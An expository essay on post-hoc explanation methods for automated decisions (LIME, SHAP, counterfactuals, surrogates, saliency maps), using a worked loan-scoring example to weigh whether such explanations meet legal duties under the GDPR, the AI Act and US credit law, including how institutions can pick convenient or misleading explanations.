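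LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a weighted sum, and Lundberg and Lee showed that Kernel SHAP is LIME with a particular choice of sample weights and no complexity penalty. With LIME's original sample weights, the figures need not add up to the score. The more important difference for a reader is that SHAP explains why the applicant's score differs from a reference score, which may come from inputs very unlike hers, while LIME describes how the model scores inputs similar to hers.

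LIME only needs to query a model, so it works with any kind. It is also quick enough that in 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees on a laptop in under three seconds, using 5,000 variants. But except in tiny examples like the loan formula, the variants are a random sample, so two runs on the same applicant can give different figures. No version of LIME is exact in the way Tree SHAP is, because a straight-line summary of a curved function leaves something out. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too irregular for a faithful linear explanation even near the case being explained. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the variants and showing the user the result. In the loan example, the officer would then see that the sum based on all eight people is off by 7.5 points.

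The paper's own examples suggest that LIME is good at exposing faulty models. One model classified messages from online discussion groups as being about atheism or Christianity, and got 94 per cent right. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. A rough explanation is enough for an engineer to spot a mistake like that, but a refused applicant may need to know whether income counted for 10 points or 25.

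### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. In their example, an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 would have received it with £45,000. They designed these explanations with the GDPR in mind and argued that they could help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without anyone having to explain how the model works internally.

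Their method searches for an altered case x′ that is as close as possible to the real case x and produces the desired output y′. The formula is

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

The squared term measures how far the model's output is from the target, and d measures how far the altered case is from the real one. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to the target.

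The loan example needs a small adjustment, because the bank accepts any score of at least 50 and no applicant can score exactly 50. The search therefore minimises d(x, x′) among the cases with f(x′) ≥ 50. No single change is enough for the applicant, since a high income or low debt alone gives only 40. The only pair of changes that passes is a high income with low debt, which scores 80, so the search returns that case.

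The Shapley values would have misled her here. Income's value is −25, so she might expect a high income to add 25 points and take her to 55, comfortably above the threshold. It would take her only to 40. Hers is one of the four cases in which the sum of attributions is wrong by 15 points when only income or debt changes. The −25 correctly describes income's average share in the difference from the reference person, but it does not show her how to get approved.

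Günther and colleagues find that this reading is safe if a model is additive, meaning that each feature adds its own amount regardless of the others. The attributions then match the effect of changing a feature. Job tenure is additive in the loan formula, so its +10 can be read this way. When features interact, this reading can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. In their example of a medical model, the attributions for age are higher for older patients, but making one particular patient older lowers the predicted risk. Changing the patient's age also changes the attributions of the other features, which a chart of the age attributions does not show.

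Counterfactuals have a weakness of their own, which is that someone has to define "close". Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely feature k varies among people. Dividing by it makes a change of £1,000 in income comparable with a change of one year in age. Adding up absolute differences, as this formula does, also tends to produce explanations that change only a few features, which makes them easier to put in a letter.

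An experiment in the paper shows how much the definition of distance matters. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distances, the search produced impossible earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the recommended distance, it changed the exam scores but not the earlier grades. It also changed race from Black to white for both Black students among the five examples.

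That result was evidence that the model treated race as relevant. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the model ignored it, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the features on which the decision depends. An applicant who suspects discrimination could therefore get a true explanation that doesn't reveal whether the model discriminated.

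The closest change is not always the most helpful. A person cannot become younger, and a new career may change both income and job tenure. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals and considering what they can realistically change. DiCE, a more recent method, searches for a varied set from the start, and Sovrano and colleagues list it among the widely used methods.

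The original method used an optimiser that follows the gradients of a model such as a neural network, so it needs access to the model's internals. Other search methods only need to query the model. Either kind of search may miss the closest case in a large model, and random starting points can lead to different answers. But checking the result takes only one query, and the other post-hoc methods have no equally simple check.

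### Global surrogates and other overall summaries

A global surrogate is a simple model that engineers fit to imitate a complex one as a whole. They collect many cases, record the complex model's output for each, and train a readable model, often a small decision tree, to predict those outputs. The outputs may differ from what actually happened to the borrowers. The engineers then test how often the surrogate agrees with the complex model on new cases. The method requires only query access to the complex model and cases that resemble the people it will score.

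A tree with two questions reproduces all eight of the bank's possible decisions. The first question is whether income is high. If it isn't, the tree predicts refusal. If it is, the second question is whether debt is low, and the tree predicts approval only if the answer is yes. The tree doesn't need job tenure, because tenure can move a score by 10 points but never across the threshold of 50.

The Shapley values gave tenure +10, but the two explanations are compatible because the Shapley values explain the score and the other explanation explains the decision. Computing Shapley values for the decision instead, with approval as 1 and refusal as 0, gives income and debt −½ each and tenure 0. Anyone who orders an explanation from a vendor should specify which output it must explain.

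The tree's reasons for an individual refusal are less trustworthy than its agreement with the model. This tree attributes the applicant's refusal to her low income and never checks her debt. But a tree that checks debt first fits the eight decisions just as well, and it attributes the refusal to her high debt. The fitting procedure has no basis for choosing between them, so the reason in her letter would depend on something as trivial as which feature comes first in the data file.

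A surrogate for the scores is only approximate. The best tree with two questions predicts 30 for everyone with a low income, 35 for those with a high income and high debt, and 75 for the rest. It captures about 90 per cent of the variation in the scores, but gives the same prediction to the person with a low income who scores 20 and the one who scores 40. More questions would fix this but make the tree larger. With hundreds of features, a tree that imitates the model closely may be as hard to read as the model. Sovrano and colleagues note that trees can oversimplify complex models and that small changes in the data can alter them considerably. Methods such as RuleFit combine rules from many trees, which improves the coverage but makes the explanation longer.

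Simpler summaries may be enough for general documents about the system, such as the account of "the relevance of the different parameters" required by the AI Act's Annex IV. A partial dependence plot shows the average output as one feature varies. For the loan formula, the average score is 30 with a low income and 55 with a high one, a rise of 25 points. A related chart with a separate line for each person would show that the rise is 10 points for some and 40 for others.

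Firms in the UK survey most often used feature importance, which ranks the features by how much they matter overall. One way to compute it is to shuffle a feature's values among people and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. Software for tree models often reports measures that take less computation, such as how many times the trees use a feature. Lundberg and colleagues showed that these measures can rank a feature lower after the model changes to rely on it more. A provider that copied such a ranking into its technical documentation could therefore misstate what its model relies on.

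### Heat maps for images

For images, each pixel is a feature, and the usual explanation is a heat map laid over the picture. Saliency maps show how strongly the output would react to a tiny change in each pixel. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, produces a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Integrated Gradients is closer to SHAP. It moves gradually from a reference image x′ to the real one x and adds up each pixel's effect along the way:

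IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

Like Shapley values, the results sum to the difference between the two outputs, and for the loan formula they are again −25, −25 and +10. All three methods need the network's gradients, so a user who can only send queries cannot run them. The methods are also of little use for tree models, whose output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. LIME can explain an image with queries alone, by greying out patches and observing how the output changes.

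## Whether an approximation can describe how a decision was made

Nearly every post-hoc method returns something simpler than the model, such as one number per feature, a small tree or a single altered case. Critics think this disqualifies post-hoc explanations in law, whatever their uses in engineering. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The law requires an account of the procedure that the organisation actually applied to the person.
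2. A post-hoc explanation is a simplified or partial description, and a different procedure produced it.
3. Such a description is not an account of the procedure applied.
4. Therefore a post-hoc explanation cannot meet the legal duty.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. If all three are true, no current or future software can enable a bank with a black-box model to lawfully explain a refusal to an applicant.

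### How much detail the law wants

The first premise comes from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but the court in that case also rejected complex formulas and step-by-step detail as explanations, so even an accurate account has to leave things out. Article 86 of the AI Act requires an explanation of only the main elements of a decision, and American lenders seldom need to give more than four reasons.

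So the premise holds only if an account of a decision can leave out some of the factors involved. Even then, the bank may not write anything false. Its letter to the loan applicant may omit her job tenure, but may not falsely give it as the reason for the refusal.

Averages are harder to classify. The Shapley calculation attributes an average of 25 points to income, but income would not change any applicant's score by 25 points. A judge could reasonably call that figure a simplification or an error, and the Court's judgment doesn't settle which it is.

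### Heat maps that barely depended on the model

The second premise is most damaging when an explanation hardly depends on the model, which can happen with images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took trained image-recognition networks, destroyed what they had learned, and checked whether the heat maps explaining their outputs changed.

The largest network tested in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" was Inception v3, which sorts photographs into categories. The researchers replaced its learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output end back to the input, and recomputed the heat maps each time. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps throughout, even when the whole network was random. The maps from plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM changed, as they should.

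With Integrated Gradients, the pattern of positive and negative pixels almost immediately stopped resembling the original, but a person looking at the map could still make out the bird in the photograph. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the reference image, so the picture remains visible in the map.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them with over 95 per cent accuracy. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model. A hospital that used one of these maps to explain a diagnosis would be describing the scan without telling the patient how the network had processed it.

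These results are eight years old, and later work has qualified them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the network's gradients unmodified, including a form of SHAP, do respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the test images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label.

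The 2018 tests are also poor evidence about methods for loan data. Shapley values would pass easily because they are calculated from the model's own scores, so a model with a different formula would give different values. But an explanation can pass these tests because it depends on the model and still misdescribe how the model works.

### Exact values that fit more than one model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) states the second premise bluntly: "Explanations must be wrong." A completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, which would make the model unnecessary. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first, and the argument against such surrogates is hard to answer. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and the people who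 receive its explanations can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

An approximation can match every prediction of the original model and still use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race, and COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear approximation could easily have misrepresented it.

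Other post-hoc methods do not imitate the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method as a function of the model, the case and the reference data, so once an engineer fixes these, the values are fully determined. Tree SHAP computes such values exactly for a lender's boosted trees, and the lender can confirm a counterfactual by querying the model once. The second premise is therefore false if it means that every post-hoc explanation distorts the model, but all such explanations are partial, which can be just as serious a problem.

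Suppose a second bank uses

score = 20 + 25·I + 25·D + 10·T

Like the first bank, the second gives the applicant 30 points and the reference person (high income, low debt, short tenure) 70. At both banks the exact Shapley values are −25 for income, −25 for debt and +10 for tenure. But a high income alone would raise her score to 55 at the second bank and get her the loan, while at the first it would raise it only to 40. The two banks could send her identical letters with exact Shapley values, and she could not tell which procedure her bank had used.

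### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their paper first circulated in 2022, and the published version dates from 2024. It covers attribution methods with two properties. If a method is complete, its attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score in the reference data:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

If an attribution method is linear and the model's score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both linear, so this holds for them.

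The theorem concerns what someone can infer from the attributions about the model's behaviour near one case, for instance whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. The person may use any rule, such as "a positive number means that more is better". Call the rule's worst success rate among models where the score rises its specificity, and its worst success rate among models where the score falls its sensitivity. Then

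specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attributions and flips a coin gets 50 per cent on both, which is as good as the inequality allows, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The reason is easy to see when the model uses a single feature, such as income. Completeness then requires the applicant's attribution to equal her score minus the average score. Raising the scores of people whose incomes are far from hers raises the average, which can lower her attribution by any amount. But the model hasn't changed near her income, so a slightly higher income would affect her score exactly as before. Any attribution can therefore occur with any behaviour near the applicant.

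The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values, and that the reference data include values outside the applicant's neighbourhood. It also assumes that the range of possible models is rich enough to join any behaviour near her to straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition. Linear models don't, and attributions do reveal how they behave. Decision trees don't strictly meet it either, because their output moves in steps, but the proof's method of changing distant people's scores seems to work for them too.

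A worst case over all possible models may also be an unfair test for a bank that uses a single, reasonably well-behaved model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tabular data (including one on credit approvals) and three of images. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and picked 20 test cases. They moved features up and down by up to 10 per cent of their range to see how each network actually behaved.

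In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The experiments did not include boosted trees, the models lenders usually use.

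Several methods avoid the theorem's limits. Gradients reliably show how a model responds to small enough changes in its input. For larger changes, an engineer can query the model repeatedly, provided its output cannot change too abruptly. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a sensitive model over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method would be unworkable for several hundred at once.

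An attribution still correctly breaks down the gap between this person's score and the reference score, which is roughly what a lender needs for its list of principal reasons. But a feature may affect the score even if its attribution is zero. An applicant who wants to know which of her data the bank used could see a zero and wrongly conclude that the bank didn't use that feature.

Günther and colleagues build on a 2025 proof that local attributions are informative only about sufficiently simple models. For more complex models, these attributions may not narrow down how the model behaves at all. With SHAP, this can happen even when features don't interact. Counterfactuals are also uninformative about arbitrarily complex functions.

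*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a partial remedy. It shows that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but attributions to whole groups can succeed. In the loan formula, treating income and debt as one group avoids having to split their 30 shared points. The pair gets −50 and tenure gets +10, and changing both income and debt would raise the applicant's score by 50.

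### When part of the truth is enough

The third premise does not hold in general. A description can be accurate even if its source did not make the decision, just as an accountant can correctly describe a bank's lending without having approved any of the loans. An incomplete description can also be accurate. "With a high income and low debt, you would have been approved" is a true statement about the bank's procedure, and the Court of Justice suggested explanations of this kind. It may be all an applicant needs if she only wants to know what to change before she reapplies.

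Rudin doubts that counterfactuals are enough for high-stakes decisions. The smallest change that reverses a decision may differ from one person to the next, and the software can't account for circumstances that aren't in its database. It might suggest that someone about to start a better-paid job pay off $1,000 of debt. This is a good reason to offer several counterfactuals, but it does not make any of them false.

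A more serious problem appears in an example by Günther and colleagues, which uses a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Increasing the person's working hours by a certain amount would change the model's output in their favour, but a further increase would change it back. A counterfactual explanation that gives the first increase is true, but almost anyone would wrongly read it as "at least this many hours".

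The third premise therefore needs rewriting. A partial description fails as an account if it is false or omits something the person needs in order to use the right in question. The insensitive heat maps fail this test, and so does a surrogate that relies on race when the model doesn't. An exact attribution or a true counterfactual may pass or fail, depending on the model and on what the person wants to do with the explanation.

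### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin would avoid the problem by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Faithfulness is only one of her reasons. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, and if staff mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current offence, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the model were interpretable, a judge could see the omission and adjust for it. Engineers also have two models to debug when a black box comes with an explanation model.

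Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of each other on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did, a benefit that a benchmark on fixed data cannot measure.

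Rudin thinks the main obstacle to using interpretable models is commercial, because nobody can charge much per prediction for a model made of three short rules. Interpretable models can also take more skill and computing time to build.

### The accuracy cost on tabular data

Older evidence mostly supports Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand's finding that simple models often achieve over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which interpretable models were slightly less accurate. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues regard *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), by Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues,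 as strong evidence against a trade-off. Their own study of 216 datasets doesn't test for a trade-off, because it compares 16 interpretable methods only with each other.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a tougher benchmark, found a clear gap. It compared 16 types of model on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053, and rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. With tuning and ensembling, the boosted-tree program LightGBM reached 1532. The explainable boosting machine, which adds up a readable curve for each feature, reached 1292, and linear models reached 919. At those ratings, LightGBM should beat the explainable boosting machine about 80 per cent of the time. With default settings, however, the two were almost level, at 1206 and 1202.

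Elo counts wins and ignores margins, so a model can get a low rating even if it loses most comparisons narrowly. The margins vary widely. *XNNTab* (2025) compared a new interpretable network with XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, on seven datasets, using an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The network was 0.002 ahead on one dataset and 0.064 behind on another. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, was 0.015 behind on one and 0.616 behind on another. A bank can learn very little about its own data from an average of such results.

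Black boxes have also improved since then. The best are now tabular foundation models, large pretrained networks that predict new cases from a table of labelled examples without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a rating of 1866 for its model on the TabArena datasets, against 1404 for LightGBM. These ratings are relative to the other entrants, so they are not comparable with the 2025 ones. Interpretable models now have to keep up with these networks rather than with boosted trees such as LightGBM.

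Researchers have responded by building interpretable models on top of the new networks. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) use a foundation model to find similar past cases, then fit a linear formula that makes the actual prediction. Across 386 evaluations, their method was 1.1 percentage points behind the foundation model TabICLv2, and it beat the boosted-tree program CatBoost in 266. On a measure of how well a method identifies the relevant features, it scored 4.7 points higher than MAPLE, an earlier method that also fits local formulas.

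*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports an even smaller loss in performance. On 55 datasets, its interpretable models, which predict by weighting past cases, came within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable opaque model, though the best opaque version was about half a point ahead.

These more accurate models are harder to read than a scorecard. In the system by Eisenberg and colleagues, each applicant gets her own formula, and the feature contributions do not show how her features affected the choice of similar cases or the resulting coefficients. The bank could tell her exactly how the formula produced her score, but not why it applied that formula to her. With a model that only weights past cases, the bank could write that she resembles certain borrowers who defaulted, but US credit law would probably not accept that as a specific reason.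 Rudin is right that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, but the interpretable models that come closest to the best black boxes in accuracy lose some of the readability that made such models attractive.

### Whether the law requires interpretable models

Neither the AI Act nor US federal law contains a general requirement to use interpretable models. The non-binding companion to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights came closest, by recommending that only transparent models be used in criminal justice and similar settings.

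Rudin proposed going much further by banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule is attractive because it would be fairly cheap and would replace arguments about benchmarks with figures from the bank's own data.

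In 2018, Rudin also complained that the GDPR required only an explanation, without making clear whether it had to be accurate, complete or faithful. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since clarified part of this, and the US consumer bureau took a similar position in a circular that it later withdrew. A bank that cannot explain its black box accurately may therefore have to choose another model, even though no rule requires it to use an interpretable one.

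### Contesting a decision with a post-hoc explanation

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) goes further than Rudin and calls post-hoc methods "structurally incapable" of supporting the kind of contestation the AI Act implicitly demands. To contest a decision, a person must be able to examine the reasoning behind it, find a specific point of disagreement and challenge it. Leonelli argues that LIME and SHAP explanations have no formal relationship to the model's reasoning, so anyone who disputes one is disputing an approximation that a different system built.

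That claim is too strong, since exact Shapley values and true counterfactuals both depend on the model itself. Leonelli also regards instability as an unavoidable result of approximating a complex function with a simpler one. But an exact method gives the same answer on every run. If two similar applicants get different explanations, the model may really treat them differently, in which case a more stable explanation would hide the difference.

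How much a post-hoc explanation helps depends on what the person wants to dispute. Suppose the bank's records are wrong, and the applicant actually has a high income and low debt. The counterfactual identifies the two entries she needs to correct for the model to approve her. If she suspects that the model used her nationality, a counterfactual would not settle the question. She may also think it unfair that a high income counts for so little when someone is in debt. To argue that, she needs to know about the term 30·I·D, which neither the counterfactual nor the simple Shapley values show. Leonelli's claim is therefore fair for disputes about the rule, though it is wrong for disputes about the data.

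Leonelli's alternative is meant for language models, which nobody can simply replace with a decision tree. Experts would first write a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. The language model would read a claimant's documents and propose values for the variables, and the network would calculate the result. A claimant could then dispute a particular link in the diagram.

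Leonelli supports the design with a thought experiment and a scenario about benefit claims. He acknowledges that the hardest part, translating ordinary language into the network's fixed variables, is unsolved. If the language model misreads a letter and records a claimant as employed, the network will calculate correctly from false information. But the claimant could see the entry and have it corrected, which would be difficult with only a list of the words that influenced the output.

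## Whether the party explaining can choose a convenient explanation

A bank that must explain a refusal can often choose among several accurate explanations, and it has reason to prefer one that gives the applicant little to dispute. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this freedom makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for the law's purposes. They wrote while the AI Act was still a draft and before the Court of Justice had ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but their argument still applies because neither the final Act nor the ruling specifies which method a bank must use.

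### The argument from opposed interests

Engineers debugging a model want the most revealing explanation they can get, and so do a company and doctors developing a skin cancer tool together. When a bank refuses an applicant, the two are in what Bordt and colleagues call an adversarial context, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank.

A bank's explanation can help a rejected applicant contest the decision, or do better next time, only if it is true. But according to Bordt and colleagues, a complicated model generally has no single true reason for its output. Someone has to choose the model, and then the explanation method, its settings and the reference input. Many of the possible choices are technically defensible. A judge who suspects that the bank made the most convenient ones therefore has no correct explanation to compare with the one it gave. Reputation is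 also a weak safeguard, because most applicants get only one explanation letter and never learn whether it misled them.

The paper's experiments show how much room the party explaining a prediction has to choose among explanations. The researchers trained a model on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then used four methods to explain its prediction for one person. An exact version of SHAP gave a lot of weight to the person's age, while a counterfactual-based method gave the most weight to capital gains. On German credit data with 20 features, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual.

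The explanation also depends on the choice of model and comparison group. Boosted trees and a logistic regression were about equally accurate on the credit data (76 and 74 per cent), but fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the trees also worked for the regression. In an artificial dataset with two groups of people, comparing one person with everyone instead of with her own group moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other.

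These examples show what can happen, but they don't show how often a bank could change the reasons in a letter. The argument also treats the developer and the user of a model as one party. Under the AI Act, the developer is often a vendor and the user a bank, and a bank that has bought a fixed explanation tool can't pick a different explanation for each applicant. But the vendor has its own reason to sell a tool whose explanations cause its customers little trouble.

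### The loan refusal with a different reference input

The loan formula shows how much an explanation can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. She has a low income, high debt and a long job tenure, and scores 30. The Shapley values below are all exact and differ only because the comparison person changes.

| Reference input | Reference score | Income | Debt | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
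| High income, low debt, short tenure | 70 | −25 | −25 | +10 |
| Low income, low debt, short tenure | 30 | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| High income, high debt, short tenure | 30 | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| All eight possible people, averaged | 42.5 | −8.75 | −8.75 | +5 |

With the reference input I = 0, D = 1, T = 0, income's share changes from −25 to 0, although the model and the applicant have not changed. The bank could then write that only her debt counted against her. If it preferred not to mention debt, it could instead use the person with a high income and high debt as the reference.

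The zero for income means only that the applicant and the reference person both have a low income. If she took it to mean that income played no part, and so only paid off her debt, the bank would refuse her again. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes the general point that when attributions add up correctly, they account for the chosen comparison but do not show that the comparison was appropriate.

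This comparison is easy to criticise because the bank would have refused the reference person too, so the comparison explains why the applicant scored the same as someone else who failed. In this example, only two of the eight possible people pass, and comparing the applicant with either gives −25 for both income and debt. But a real lender approves people with many different profiles, so it could choose an approved person with a low income and large savings, and income would again disappear from the explanation.

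American credit law limits this choice, because a lender may not leave out a principal reason for a refusal. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a change to Regulation B that year removed its effects test, which covered neutral practices with discriminatory results, but did not change the duty to give the principal reasons. A letter that mentioned only debt would arguably break this rule. To show that, the applicant would need a way to identify the principal reasons that does not depend on the bank's choice of method. A few queries to the model are enough to do this for the loan formula, but the regulation's official commentary does not settle how to do it for a model with hundreds of features.

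### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the person. Nearly all thought the figures could not be compared between methods.

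The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that explanations A and B have in common:

feature agreement = |topₖ(A) ∩ topₖ(B)| / k

For the loan applicant, the top two features are income and debt if the reference person scores 70, but debt and tenure if the reference person has a low income and low debt. The two explanations share one of their top two features, so feature agreement is ½. Three stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The remaining two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, using either a rank correlation or the proportion of feature pairs that are in the same order in both.

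Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models for tables, text and images. On data about criminal defendants with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which has more features. Random sampling explains little of this disagreement, because the researchers ran the methods until the results settled. On images, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.9. Four of the six methods need gradients, which boosted trees don't have, so a lender using such trees could not have chosen them.

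In a separate survey, 25 academics and practitioners compared pairs of explanations and chose which to rely on when the two disagreed. They often preferred a method because of its theory or publication date, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Of the fourteen who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested a measure such as fidelity. The sample is small, but it suggests that an honest bank may have no better justification for its choice of method than a dishonest one.

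Sarpong and Commey think much of this disagreement is only apparent. In their protocol, an engineer first checks that two methods explain the same output with the same features. The engineer then checks that both methods use the same reference input and fill in missing features in the same way, and finally checks how large the sampling errors are. The methods really disagree only if their explanations still differ after these checks. By this test, none of the rows in the loan table conflict, because each is the answer to a different question.

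They are right, and this weakens the claim that there is no ground truth for explanations. Once someone fixes the question, an exact method has one correct answer. But the bank chooses the question, and the applicant receives only one answer. Bordt and colleagues anticipate the objection that their four methods measure different things, and reply that this is their point.

### Explanations that hide discrimination

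Choosing among explanations does the most harm when it hides an unlawful reason. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can build a model that decides purely by race and still gets innocent-looking explanations from both methods. The methods rely partly on the model's outputs for artificial cases, which can differ from its outputs for real people.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that such concealment remains possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, as long as auditors rely on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model. The survey treats this as a limit on what explanations can guarantee, not as a reason to stop auditing them. Detection has improved somewhat. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated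 the attack and found that a new measure, AXE, always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. That result covers one known form of deception, and anyone designing a new form would presumably test it against AXE before using it.

Ordinary technical choices are harder to object to than a model built to deceive. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, grouped people's ages into bands before computing the explanation and left the model unchanged. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran a more controlled test on 120 people with six ways of grouping ages. SHAP's figure for age changed by more than its normal variation between runs under all six groupings, while LIME's did so under only two. But the ranking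 of the features barely changed, and the top three usually stayed the same. Routine grouping would therefore seldom alter a letter that lists the main reasons, though a lender that searched for a convenient grouping might find one that did.

A lender can also choose a model for the explanations it produces. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models can give different attributions even when their predictions agree. *X Hacking* (2024) searched models built by automated software and found some that reversed a feature's apparent effect, but warned that finding a suitable one may take too long to be practical.

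Counterfactuals are easy to check, but a lender can still choose which one to give. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender who tells a woman that she would have got her loan with a higher income and two more years of work. This is true, but the lender leaves out that she would also have got it if she were a man. The paper calls an explanation cherry-picked if the lender's own rule for choosing explanations would have ranked another one first.

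To test whether an auditor would notice that sensitive features such as sex had been left out of explanations, researchers generated counterfactuals for 500 people in a census dataset, with and without permission to change those features. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average, which made them look better even though the search had fewer options. An auditor therefore could not reliably identify them by their quality. In another test, an auditor who compared ten people's explanations with the lender's stated rule would have found no violations, while checking 100 people would have exposed eight.

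Still, an investigator who suspects sex discrimination can change the woman's sex in the input and see whether the decision changes, without having to prove that the lender was selective. This test requires access to the model and works only if sex is one of the features. If the lender left sex out, the model may rely on other features that correlate with it, and the investigator would have to compare results for many men and women.

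### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies tend to worry instead that explanations reveal too much. Nannini lists lost trade secrets, privacy breaches and gaming by users among the risks to companies. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) point out that counterfactuals are most useful to rejected applicants but also help anyone who wants to game the model.

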